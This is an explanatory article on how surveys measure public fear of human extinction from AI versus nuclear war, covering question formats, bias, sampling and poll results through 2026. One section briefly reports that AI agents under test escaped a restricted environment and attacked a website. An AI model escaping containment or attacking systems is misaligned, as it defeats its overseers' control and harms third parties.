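# Public attitudes toward extinction risk from AI and nuclear weapons

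## What surveys about human extinction measure

Human extinction means the death of every human being. A nuclear war that killed most people would be a catastrophe but not extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Pollsters have asked the public about nuclear war since 1945 and about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly in recent years. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023, more than half of them from the last two years of that period.

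Much of the difficulty in reading polls about extinction lies in distinguishing attitudes such as what people think the world should prioritise and how much they worry day to day. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled US adults in June 2023, it estimated that 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 68% worried in their daily lives at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects. Both figures can be right, because a person can consider the risk a global priority without worrying much about AI on an ordinary day.

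### Five attitudes

Take an invented respondent, Ruth, a bus driver of 58 who fills in a questionnaire about extinction from AI.

| Attitude | Meaning | Ruth's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived likelihood | How probable she thinks the outcome is | About 5% by 2100 |
| Concern | How worried she is about it | Very worried |
| Acceptability | Whether she would tolerate the outcome, or a given chance of it | Nothing above one in a million |
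| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the things she cares about or votes on | Ninth of ten, well below rent and health care |
| Resignation (fatalism) | Whether she believes that nobody can prevent it, so that trying is pointless | Strongly agrees |

Ruth's answers are consistent. A one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies, including her grandchildren, is reason enough to worry, and she can worry about it and still vote based on her rent. But a journalist who saw only one row of the table could describe her as alarmed, doubtful, indifferent or resigned, depending on the row. Her answers on nuclear war might show the opposite pattern, with her putting the risk at 20% but hardly thinking about it because she has lived with nuclear weapons since childhood.

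Efficacy, the opposite of resignation, is the belief that one's own action, or collective action, can change the outcome. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. Someone may think her own vote counts for nothing and still believe that a treaty between governments would work, so a pollster who asks only about personal influence learns little about whether she thinks prevention is possible.

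Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions in the surveys they examined dealt with what people know or believe about AI, 7% with behaviour and only 4% with emotion. They also warn that acceptability has no settled meaning, since some researchers include what a person would do about a technology and others only how the person judges it. *Perception versus preference*, a 2021 COVID-19 study, measured people's perceptions of risk separately from their preferences about taking risks. The distinction also matters for extinction, because someone who calls the risk acceptable may think the chance tiny, or may think it large and not mind very much. An acceptability answer is hard to interpret without a question about likelihood as well.

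### A weapon that exists and a forecast

Respondents have more to draw on when they judge the threat from nuclear weapons than when they judge the threat from AI. Nuclear weapons exist, and the United States dropped two of them on Japanese cities in 1945. A respondent can picture a nuclear war, even though scientists dispute whether it could kill everyone. Extinction by AI is a forecast about what more capable systems might do, and a respondent has to imagine both the system and how it would kill people. Answers about AI therefore depend more on how the pollster describes the threat. The word "AI" also covers chatbots, facial recognition and driverless cars, so two people who answer the same question may have different technologies in mind.

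The chance of extinction through nuclear war is the chance of the war multiplied by the chance that it would leave nobody alive. If someone thinks nuclear war is 30% likely and would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, they put the chance of extinction at 3%. Polls on whether nuclear war is likely measure only the first of these probabilities. Pollsters who ask about AI often ask how likely it is to wipe out humanity, so their results can't be compared directly with those of polls on nuclear war.

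On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that did much to link the threats of AI and nuclear weapons. According to the statement, the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, as it should other "societal-scale risks" like pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that a preamble explained why the statement was so short. People found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion.

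Many polls have since reused the statement, but agreeing with it commits a respondent to little. It contains no probability, date or policy. It calls nuclear war a societal-scale risk, which is weaker than calling it a risk of extinction. The press release's headline made a stronger claim, putting the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but respondents can agree with the statement without believing that the two dangers are equally large. They may think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still want somebody to work on the risk. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the statement might not support the specific policies that would make AI a comparable priority.

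### How the question shapes the answer

The statement also lends itself to the most common question format, which is also one of the weakest: asking respondents whether they agree or disagree. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the nonpartisan US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that this bias is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* extends the point to conspiracy theories, where researchers often ask people to endorse or reject a single claim. In surveys about extinction, the bias can raise both the share who agree that AI could end humanity and the share who agree that nobody can stop AI, so a pollster who uses both statements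 may make the public look more frightened and more fatalistic than it is. Pew recommends making respondents choose between two opposed statements instead.

Questions about degrees of concern, from "not at all" to "very", avoid that problem, but respondents have no common standard for what counts as "very" concerned. They also don't have to choose between worries, so a respondent can be very concerned about ten things. Earlier questions can affect answers too. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they had just been asked about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they had not. Asking five questions about AI disasters could similarly increase the worry people report in a sixth.

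Other pollsters show a list of dangers and ask which is the most likely to end humanity, which prompts people to choose something on the list. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it in their own words. Of the people who answered freely, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. So a list that includes AI will produce more mentions of AI than an open question would, while an open question misses people who fear AI but don't think of it when asked. How specific the options are also affects the answers. In 2002, 34% of Americans wanted the president to focus on "foreign policy" rather than domestic policy, but 52% did when Pew replaced that phrase with "the war on terrorism".

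A ranking of possible causes also doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible must still pick a most likely cause, and that answer counts as much as one from someone who expects extinction within ten years.

To measure how likely people think extinction is, a pollster can offer words such as "unlikely" and "very likely", but then has to guess what people mean by them. In the interviews for *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public placed the start of a "high" risk anywhere from 0.5% to 60%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words with numbers in an experiment on 1,202 people. With numbers, people agreed more about what was meant and separated low from high probabilities more clearly.

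The best-known problem with asking for percentages is a surplus of answers at exactly 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and traced the surplus to questions that left respondents to supply a number unaided. It disappeared when respondents saw an explicit scale. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) proposed that people have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and use it to mean that they do not know. An average treats these answers as real estimates. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9%, but the median, the middle answer, is 1%. For questions about extinction, the median is usually safer than the mean, and the full distribution of answers is better than either.

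A slider from 0 to 100 should reduce the number of 50% answers, but it doesn't help with very small probabilities. A respondent who believes the chance is one in a million can choose 0, which is too low, or 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a different format in a public survey connected with its 2022 forecasting tournament. College graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100, but when the institute asked the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The second version also gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, which may have lowered the answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the format alone. Still, the two medians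 differ by a factor of 750,000, so it is unlikely that both reflect settled beliefs.

Many respondents probably have no belief about human extinction until somebody asks. Dreksler and colleagues describe a view from political science that people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. A "don't know" option lets respondents decline to answer, but only 11% of the AI questions in the database had one. Some people answer even when they have nothing to base an answer on. When the polling company Ipsos asked Britons in 2022 about a politician it had made up, 12% claimed to know at least a fair amount about the candidate.

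### Who answers

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew builds its American Trends Panel this way, by randomly sampling home addresses. It then weights the answers, counting those from under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Opt-in panels recruit people through advertisements, social media or email lists, usually in return for small rewards. Pollsters can weight these panels too, but while weighting corrects for having too few people over 65, it can't correct for the fact that those who join online panels may think differently about AI from those who don't. Of the 112 AI studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some adjustment and 43% used unadjusted online samples.

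Opt-in panels also attract people who click through surveys for the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 US respondents trap questions; 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one trap. Before any screening, 7% said yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things, compared with 1% to 2% in probability panels in an earlier Pew study. Removing everyone who failed a trap reduced the 7% to 1%. Another common check, matching respondents to the electoral register, made the problem worse because it removed many honest people who preferred not to give their names.

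Respondents who say yes to anything distort a poll most when few people hold the view it measures. If 1% of the public would welcome human extinction and 7% of a sample say yes to anything, the poll will report about 8%. Something like this seems to have happened in December 2023, when an opt-in poll suggested that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust. Pew repeated the poll with its own panel and found very few who did, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* recounts. A good opt-in poll may be accurate enough when opinion is split nearly evenly, but small percentages from such polls are suspect, especially for extreme views.

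Some surveys sample self-selected audiences. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among 89 attendees, the median probability of catastrophe after the event was 70%. The question covered "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, on the assumption that AI development went ahead unimpeded. Because the attendees had chosen to come to a talk on the subject, the result cannot be generalized to the public. Polls of a newspaper's or website's readers have the same defect, even when many people reply.

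Most published polls come with a margin of error, which accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled. For a random sample of n people of whom a share p give some answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true figure. For a subgroup of 100, the margin is nearly 10 points. The formula leaves out bogus answers, refusals to take part, and the effects of question wording and format. It also assumes a random sample, which opt-in panels don't have. A three-point rise between two polls with identical questions may be chance, while a thirty-point gap between polls that asked different questions is usually due more to the difference in questions.

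## Which threat people fear more: AI and nuclear war in ranked polls

Comparing AI with nuclear war is easiest when the same respondents answer the same question about both. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gave respondents no other danger to compare AI with. It found that 19% of 20,810 US adults were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned. The respondents had just answered a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and in the press, the polling company redesigned the survey to ask the same question about AI and nuclear war, and put it to 1,000 US adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023.

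### Nine possible causes

In the new questionnaire, YouGov first asked respondents how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned they were about that. It then showed them nine possible causes and asked how likely each was to end humanity. For each cause, respondents were next asked how concerned they were about it, unless they had answered "impossible."

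| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | – |
| Climate change | 52% | – |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | – |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

(A dash marks a likelihood that YouGov's article does not give.)

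For AI, 10% said "impossible", 18% were very concerned and 28% were somewhat concerned. The combined 46% who were concerned matches the first poll, which suggests that the earlier questions about AI had not inflated concern much. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. The screen for people who thought it impossible could only lower concern, while the list of other disasters might have raised it.

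AI came fifth by concern but seventh by perceived likelihood, ahead of infertility and aliens. Fewer people worried about an asteroid than about AI, yet more thought an asteroid likely to wipe out humanity. The widest gap between the two measures was for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely and 42% were concerned about. Some believers may expect such an end without dreading it. In YouGov's poll *The Rapture* (2025), 9% of Americans said thinking about the end of the world made them excited, and 52% said it made them neither excited nor scared.

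One respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including aliens. Some of these people may worry about everything, and others may have answered carelessly, as some members of opt-in panels such as YouGov's do. Their answers raise the percentage for every cause by about the same amount, so they distort the percentages more than the ranking.

### Less concern about extinction in general

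Only 43% of the sample were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic, climate change or AI causing it. This looks illogical, because the end of the human race in general includes its end by any of these causes. Since 17% were unconcerned about all nine causes, 83% were concerned about at least one. So at least 40% of the sample were concerned about a particular cause of extinction after saying that they were not concerned about extinction in general, or weren't sure.

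YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. The chance that humanity ends includes the chance that nuclear weapons end it, so nobody can consistently put the first at 10% and the second at 15%.

The label only partly fits, because the rule applies to probabilities, not to levels of concern. A person asked about "the end of the human race" has to think of a cause unaided, and may think of none, or of something distant like the sun burning out. Nuclear weapons are easier to picture, and people worry more readily about what they can picture than about an abstraction. Question order may also have mattered, because YouGov asked the general question before mentioning any cause. The figure might well have been higher if YouGov had asked it again at the end, after naming nine disasters.

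The likelihood answers show a similar pattern, though they don't strictly contradict each other. About half of respondents (51%) thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within 1,000 years, while 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe it out. The nuclear question had no time limit, so someone could consistently expect nuclear weapons to end humanity, but only after 1,000 years. Probably few people had such a distant date in mind.

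Naming a cause probably raises concern about it, so the 46% for AI and the 66% for nuclear weapons overstate how many Americans would have brought up each threat themselves. This affects the absolute numbers more than the comparison between AI and nuclear war.

### The age gap

Among adults under 30, 60% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war. If about two-thirds of every age group worried about nuclear weapons, concern about AI trailed by about 36 points among the oldest respondents and about six among the youngest.

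The age gaps for climate change, asteroids, aliens, infertility and acts of God were about as large as the gap for AI, so the AI gap doesn't show that young people have singled out AI. Nuclear weapons and world war are the exceptions, perhaps because older people grew up with the Cold War. Younger respondents were also more worried about extinction in general (62% against 29%), partly because more of them expect it soon. Thirty per cent of adults under 30 thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over.

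Frequent users of AI tools were also more concerned about AI than people who never used them (63% compared with 37%), while the two groups hardly differed on nuclear weapons. Age may explain some of this difference if the frequent users were younger.

### Later answers to the AI question

YouGov has since repeated the question about AI without the other eight causes, including in November 2023. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported a later result, from late 2024. Two YouGov articles cover more recent polls, one from March 2025 and one from that June (YouGov, 2025). The last row below comes from a YouGov survey about technology in general.

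| Date of poll | Respondents | Named cause | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | AI | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | AI | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | AI | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | AI | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | AI | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | AI | 43% |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 | "a technology" | 41% |

The six AI results are close enough in wording to compare, although the questions appeared in different contexts. The second had the "impossible" screen, and the 2025 polls included the item among many other questions about AI. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, too much for sampling error alone to explain. The six-point rebound in 2025 is less certain, because each poll has a margin of error of about four points and chance alone could produce a difference of nearly six.

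The 2026 result does not belong in that series because "a technology" includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. Yet about as many people worried about AI alone. Respondents again showed no more concern about a broad category than about one of its members, although here the two figures come from different polls.

A still newer question departs further from the original wording. In a poll of 29 May–1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, a claim it adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, but the answers don't establish that. The claim is that death is certain once somebody builds the system, so a respondent who put the chance at 30% would have to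 disagree but might still be very concerned.

None of these later polls asked about nuclear weapons in the same terms, so they can't show whether fear of AI has grown relative to fear of nuclear war since 2023. Only polls that ask respondents to choose between causes can show that.

### Choosing one cause

Rethink Priorities (2023) ran such a poll in the same month as YouGov, partly because its researchers thought the word "concerned" was ambiguous. Respondents might take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious it makes them, so the researchers asked about each separately. They recruited 2,444 Americans through the online survey platform Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population.

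When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 42% of people chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked last of the five named causes. Climate change came second with 27%, followed by asteroids (9%) and pandemics (8%).

Asking people to pick only one risk exaggerates the gap between first place and the rest. Suppose everyone in a country thinks nuclear war is the most likely cause and AI the second most likely. AI would then score 0%, even though everyone ranks it above climate change, pandemics and asteroids. A member of the research team told a reader that many people might rank AI second and the results would not show it.

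An estimated 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The 22% is far higher than the 4% who made AI their first choice, although the most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". YouGov's 44% is higher still, but its question had no time limit and used the label "somewhat likely", which is easier to agree to than "moderately likely".

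Rethink Priorities also checked whether embarrassment led respondents to understate their concern. It asked them what share of other Americans would call extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, on the theory that people describe others' unfashionable views more candidly than their own. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who gave that answer for themselves. The gap could mean that a few respondents hid their fears, or that people are bad at estimating what others believe.

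### Choosing up to three

YouGov's British tracker lets respondents pick up to three causes from a list instead of just one. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most* reported that in the first wave, in September 2016, 38% chose nuclear war, 31% climate change, 27% a pandemic and 26% a meteor strike. Only 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". By January 2022, climate change (42%) had almost caught up with nuclear war (43%), according to YouGov (2022).

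When YouGov next asked, after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% of Britons chose nuclear war, 18 points more than in January, while the shares for other causes hardly changed. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share choosing AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%.

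As more Britons chose AI as a cause of extinction, the share who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed around one in ten. News about AI seems to have changed which cause people thought of but to have had little effect on how likely they thought extinction was.

In the same tracker, respondents say which dangers the government should prepare for, and they can choose more than one. In 2023, 64% wanted contingency plans for AI, up from 27% in 2016, and 88% wanted them for nuclear threats. AI was 24 points behind nuclear threats on this question and 38 points behind as a likely cause.

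Field (2025), in *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, lists another British wave of 2,225 respondents from January 2025 but gives no results. The latest rankings that include both threats appear to be from American polls in which YouGov used the British wording. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 adult citizens in mid-August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. In another YouGov poll six weeks later, 51% chose nuclear war and 12% chose AI. The four-point drop for AI is about as large as chance could produce, and the September respondents had just answered questions about the Book of Revelation and the end of the world.

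In August, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over, so the young were again about twice as likely to fear it. But nuclear war led AI by 40 points among the young and 45 among the old, whereas the two threats had nearly tied among young people in the 2023 question, which asked about concern and did not make them choose. Even fewer people chose an alien invasion (2% in August 2025), although 25% had been at least somewhat concerned about one in 2023.

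### Naming causes without a list

For *British public perception of existential risks*, Rethink Priorities researchers Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents wrote their answers in three empty boxes, so that a list would not prompt them. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024, again through Prolific. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand.

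Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. AI was at 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

Nuclear war may have lost first place because of how the answers were categorized. People who wrote "war" or "world war" without mentioning nuclear weapons went into a separate category. The appendix in Rethink Priorities' online version shows that people who named nuclear weapons tended not to name war as well, probably because many thought one covered the other. When Elsey and Moss combined war with weapons of mass destruction, the total came to 75%, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems together. AI trails whether or not the categories are combined. Some of the people who wrote "war" must have had nuclear weapons in mind, though the survey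 can't show how many.

AI's 9% is about half of the 17% it got from YouGov's list a year earlier. Elsey and Moss's format should have raised AI's share, since nearly all of their respondents filled three boxes, whereas YouGov's chose about two causes on average. The extra answers did help climate change, which rose from 38% to 58%. Elsey and Moss speculate that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but fear that it sounds silly. The surveys also differed in date, panel and time horizon. Still, AI's share was similarly low in an earlier open-answer study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, where about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

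When respondents can choose only a limited number of threats, each answer also depends on the others. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans chose climate change. Republicans were a little more likely to choose AI (18% against 12%), perhaps only because fewer of them had used a choice on climate change. Elsey and Moss suggest the same explanation for their finding that voters for Reform, a right-wing British party, tended to name AI most often. In 2026, YouGov asked about concern that a technology would end humanity, without making respondents choose between dangers, and more Democrats than Republicans were concerned (46% against 37%).

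### How far AI trails nuclear war

| Question format | Poll | Nuclear | AI | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate concern about each cause | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 66% | 46% | 20 |
| Rate likelihood of each cause | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 70% | 44% | 26 |
| Choose one cause | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 42% | 4% | 38 |
| Choose up to three | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | 55% | 17% | 38 |
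| Name three, no list | Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | 42% | 9% | 33 |
| Choose up to three | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 55% | 16% | 39 |
| Choose up to three | YouGov, US, September 2025 | 51% | 12% | 39 |

Nuclear war or nuclear weapons ranks above AI in every row. Two organisations ran the polls in the United States and Britain over more than two years, so the order is fairly secure for both countries up to late 2025, although all the samples came from online panels.

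The size of the gap between the two threats is much less certain. Nuclear weapons lead by a factor of about 1.4 when Americans rate their concern and by a factor of more than ten when they pick a single cause. Both figures come from April 2023, so events are unlikely to explain the difference. People who fear nuclear war more can still report concern about AI on a rating scale, but not when they must pick one cause.

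## How likely people think extinction from AI is

Published figures for how likely people think extinction from AI is range from 2% to 63%, partly because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. A group of college graduates estimated a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone who puts the chance at 2% could still call the risk moderate, given what is at stake.

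### Shares of people who call it likely

YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo on 23–27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents rated the likelihood of several possible futures for AI. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports the results.

| Statement about AI | Somewhat or very likely |
| --- | --- |
| It will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
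| It will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| It will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| It will become advanced enough to help cure cancer and stop climate change | 60% |
| It will destroy humanity | 53% |

A majority rated each statement likely, even though some of the statements seem to conflict. Since 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it would probably become too intellectually advanced to control, at least 24% must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, because people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, but few respondents can have had this in mind. More probably, some of them found whatever they read at least somewhat likely, since they never had to choose between the statements. The 53% therefore probably overstates how many Americans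 would say unprompted that AI will destroy humanity.

In April 2023, 44% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. The 53% in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that the fear has spread, because the question's context changed. In 2023 AI was one of nine listed causes of extinction, while in 2025 the question appeared among other predictions about AI. That change alone could easily produce the nine-point difference.

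The figure was much lower in Australia in the same month. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults on 2–4 October 2025. Asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. The other 75% said no, so the published result has no "don't know" category.

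Taken literally, this question calls for a yes from anyone who sees even a 1% chance, but three-quarters of Australians said no. They may have thought the chance negligible over twenty years or taken "a risk" to mean a serious one, and a yes-or-no question can't show which. The question was about what people believe, not how much they worry, although Roy Morgan described the five-point rise as an increase in concern.

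Australians aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to say yes (32%). Among those aged 18 to 24, 22% said yes, almost the same as among those aged 65 and over (21%). American polls on concern show a steadier decline with age, so the age pattern may differ between countries, or between concern about extinction and its perceived likelihood. Extinction doesn't seem to be what most Australians dislike about AI. In the same survey, 65% said AI creates more problems than it solves, and the reasons they gave most often were lost thinking skills, inaccurate answers, environmental damage, misinformation and lost jobs.

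### After the break-ins of July 2026

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026, while warnings about AI were in the headlines. Current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped a restricted environment and attacked the website Hugging Face. A report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant lists that episode among the causes for alarm about AI.

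According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw no risk. About 15% chose none of these answers.

The 63% in the headlines combines the top three of five possible answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the result as about two-thirds warning of moderate risk, which makes opinion sound more uniform than it was. "Moderate" was the middle answer, which people without a firm view tend to choose. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% has no obvious answer to pick, and may choose "moderate" because "very small" sounds dismissive about the end of humanity.

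People who voted for Trump and for Harris in 2024 were equally likely to choose the most alarming answer, at 17% each, but more Harris voters (26%) than Trump voters (17%) chose "significant risk". Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of all respondents thought AI executives were sincere in warning that the technology could destroy humanity, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing. Some respondents may therefore have been repeating what they had heard from the industry that week.

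It is hard to tell whether the break-ins changed people's minds, because none of the September polls repeats an earlier question about likelihood. Around the start of June, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In September, 37% of adults chose "almost certain" or "significant risk". The ten-point difference might reflect the summer's events, but it might equally reflect the wording, since a risk can be significant without being likely.

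In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a total of 73%. In June 2025, YouGov had found far fewer people (43%) concerned about AI ending the human race. But Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially" threaten survival, which is much easier to be concerned about than an actual end of the human race.

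The Quinnipiac University Poll repeated one question from before July, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. The break-ins therefore don't seem to have made Americans more negative about AI in general, although people may have come to see it as more dangerous to humanity without expecting it to harm their own daily lives. Even after the break-ins, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though harming people is far short of causing extinction.

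### Estimates in per cent

When pollsters ask for a number, the typical answer is far lower than polls with verbal answer options suggest. On 2–3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjustment to the US population, the most common answer was about 1%, the median about 15% and the mean 26%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

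One set of answers can produce three such different summaries. Suppose eleven people reply, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 15, 20, 40, 50, 50, 98

The mode, or most common answer, is 1%. The median, the sixth of the eleven answers in order, is 15%. The answers add up to 286, so dividing by 11 gives a mean of 26%. A journalist could report any of the three as the typical view, though nobody in the group said 26% and only one person thought extinction more likely than not.

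The mode can also mislead, because people who consider extinction nearly impossible have little choice but to answer 0% or 1%, while people who think it a real possibility can spread their answers over dozens of numbers. In the invented group, 1% is the most common answer even though eight of the eleven people gave a different answer.

A survey linked to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a lower figure. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that the 912 college graduates surveyed put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, and the median for extinction from any cause was 5%. In the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) estimated the risks to humanity.

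That is far below Rethink Priorities' 15%, even though both surveys asked for a probability by 2100. The samples differed, since one was all graduates. Timing may also have mattered, because Rethink Priorities polled six months after the release of ChatGPT and three days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Its respondents also read and rated that statement in the survey, which could have raised their estimates if they did so first.

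In the tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and nuclear experts put the risk from nuclear technology at 0.55%. Superforecasters put the risks at 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear technology. Both pairs of estimates make extinction from AI a little over five times as likely, whereas the public usually names nuclear war first. The forecasters may have expected a nuclear war to leave survivors.

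Mandel concludes that experts and the public both see AI as the greatest danger. The graduates' 2% estimate is weak support for this because it covers only AI, and nuclear war has ranked higher in polls that asked the same people about both.

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023. They showed respondents eighteen harmful things that advanced AI might do, in random order. Respondents used a slider from 0% to 100%, instead of typing a number, to rate how likely each was within "the next decade or two", and also rated how much damage it would do. Both groups thought existential outcomes, which included dystopia and the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, were much less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical harms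 such as unstable labour markets or lost privacy. Voters rated existential outcomes as more likely than experts did.

The slider started at zero, which may have lowered answers. The introduction may have raised them, because it told respondents that advanced AI was expected to transform society and that the survey was about which risks were most concerning. Weighting the voters to resemble the electorate also made the estimates less precise. After the researchers' correction for weighting, the 396 voters are equivalent to a simple random sample of about 140, which gives percentages a margin of error of about 8 points. The survey is precise enough to show that voters consider extinction less likely than lost privacy, but not whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or 20%.

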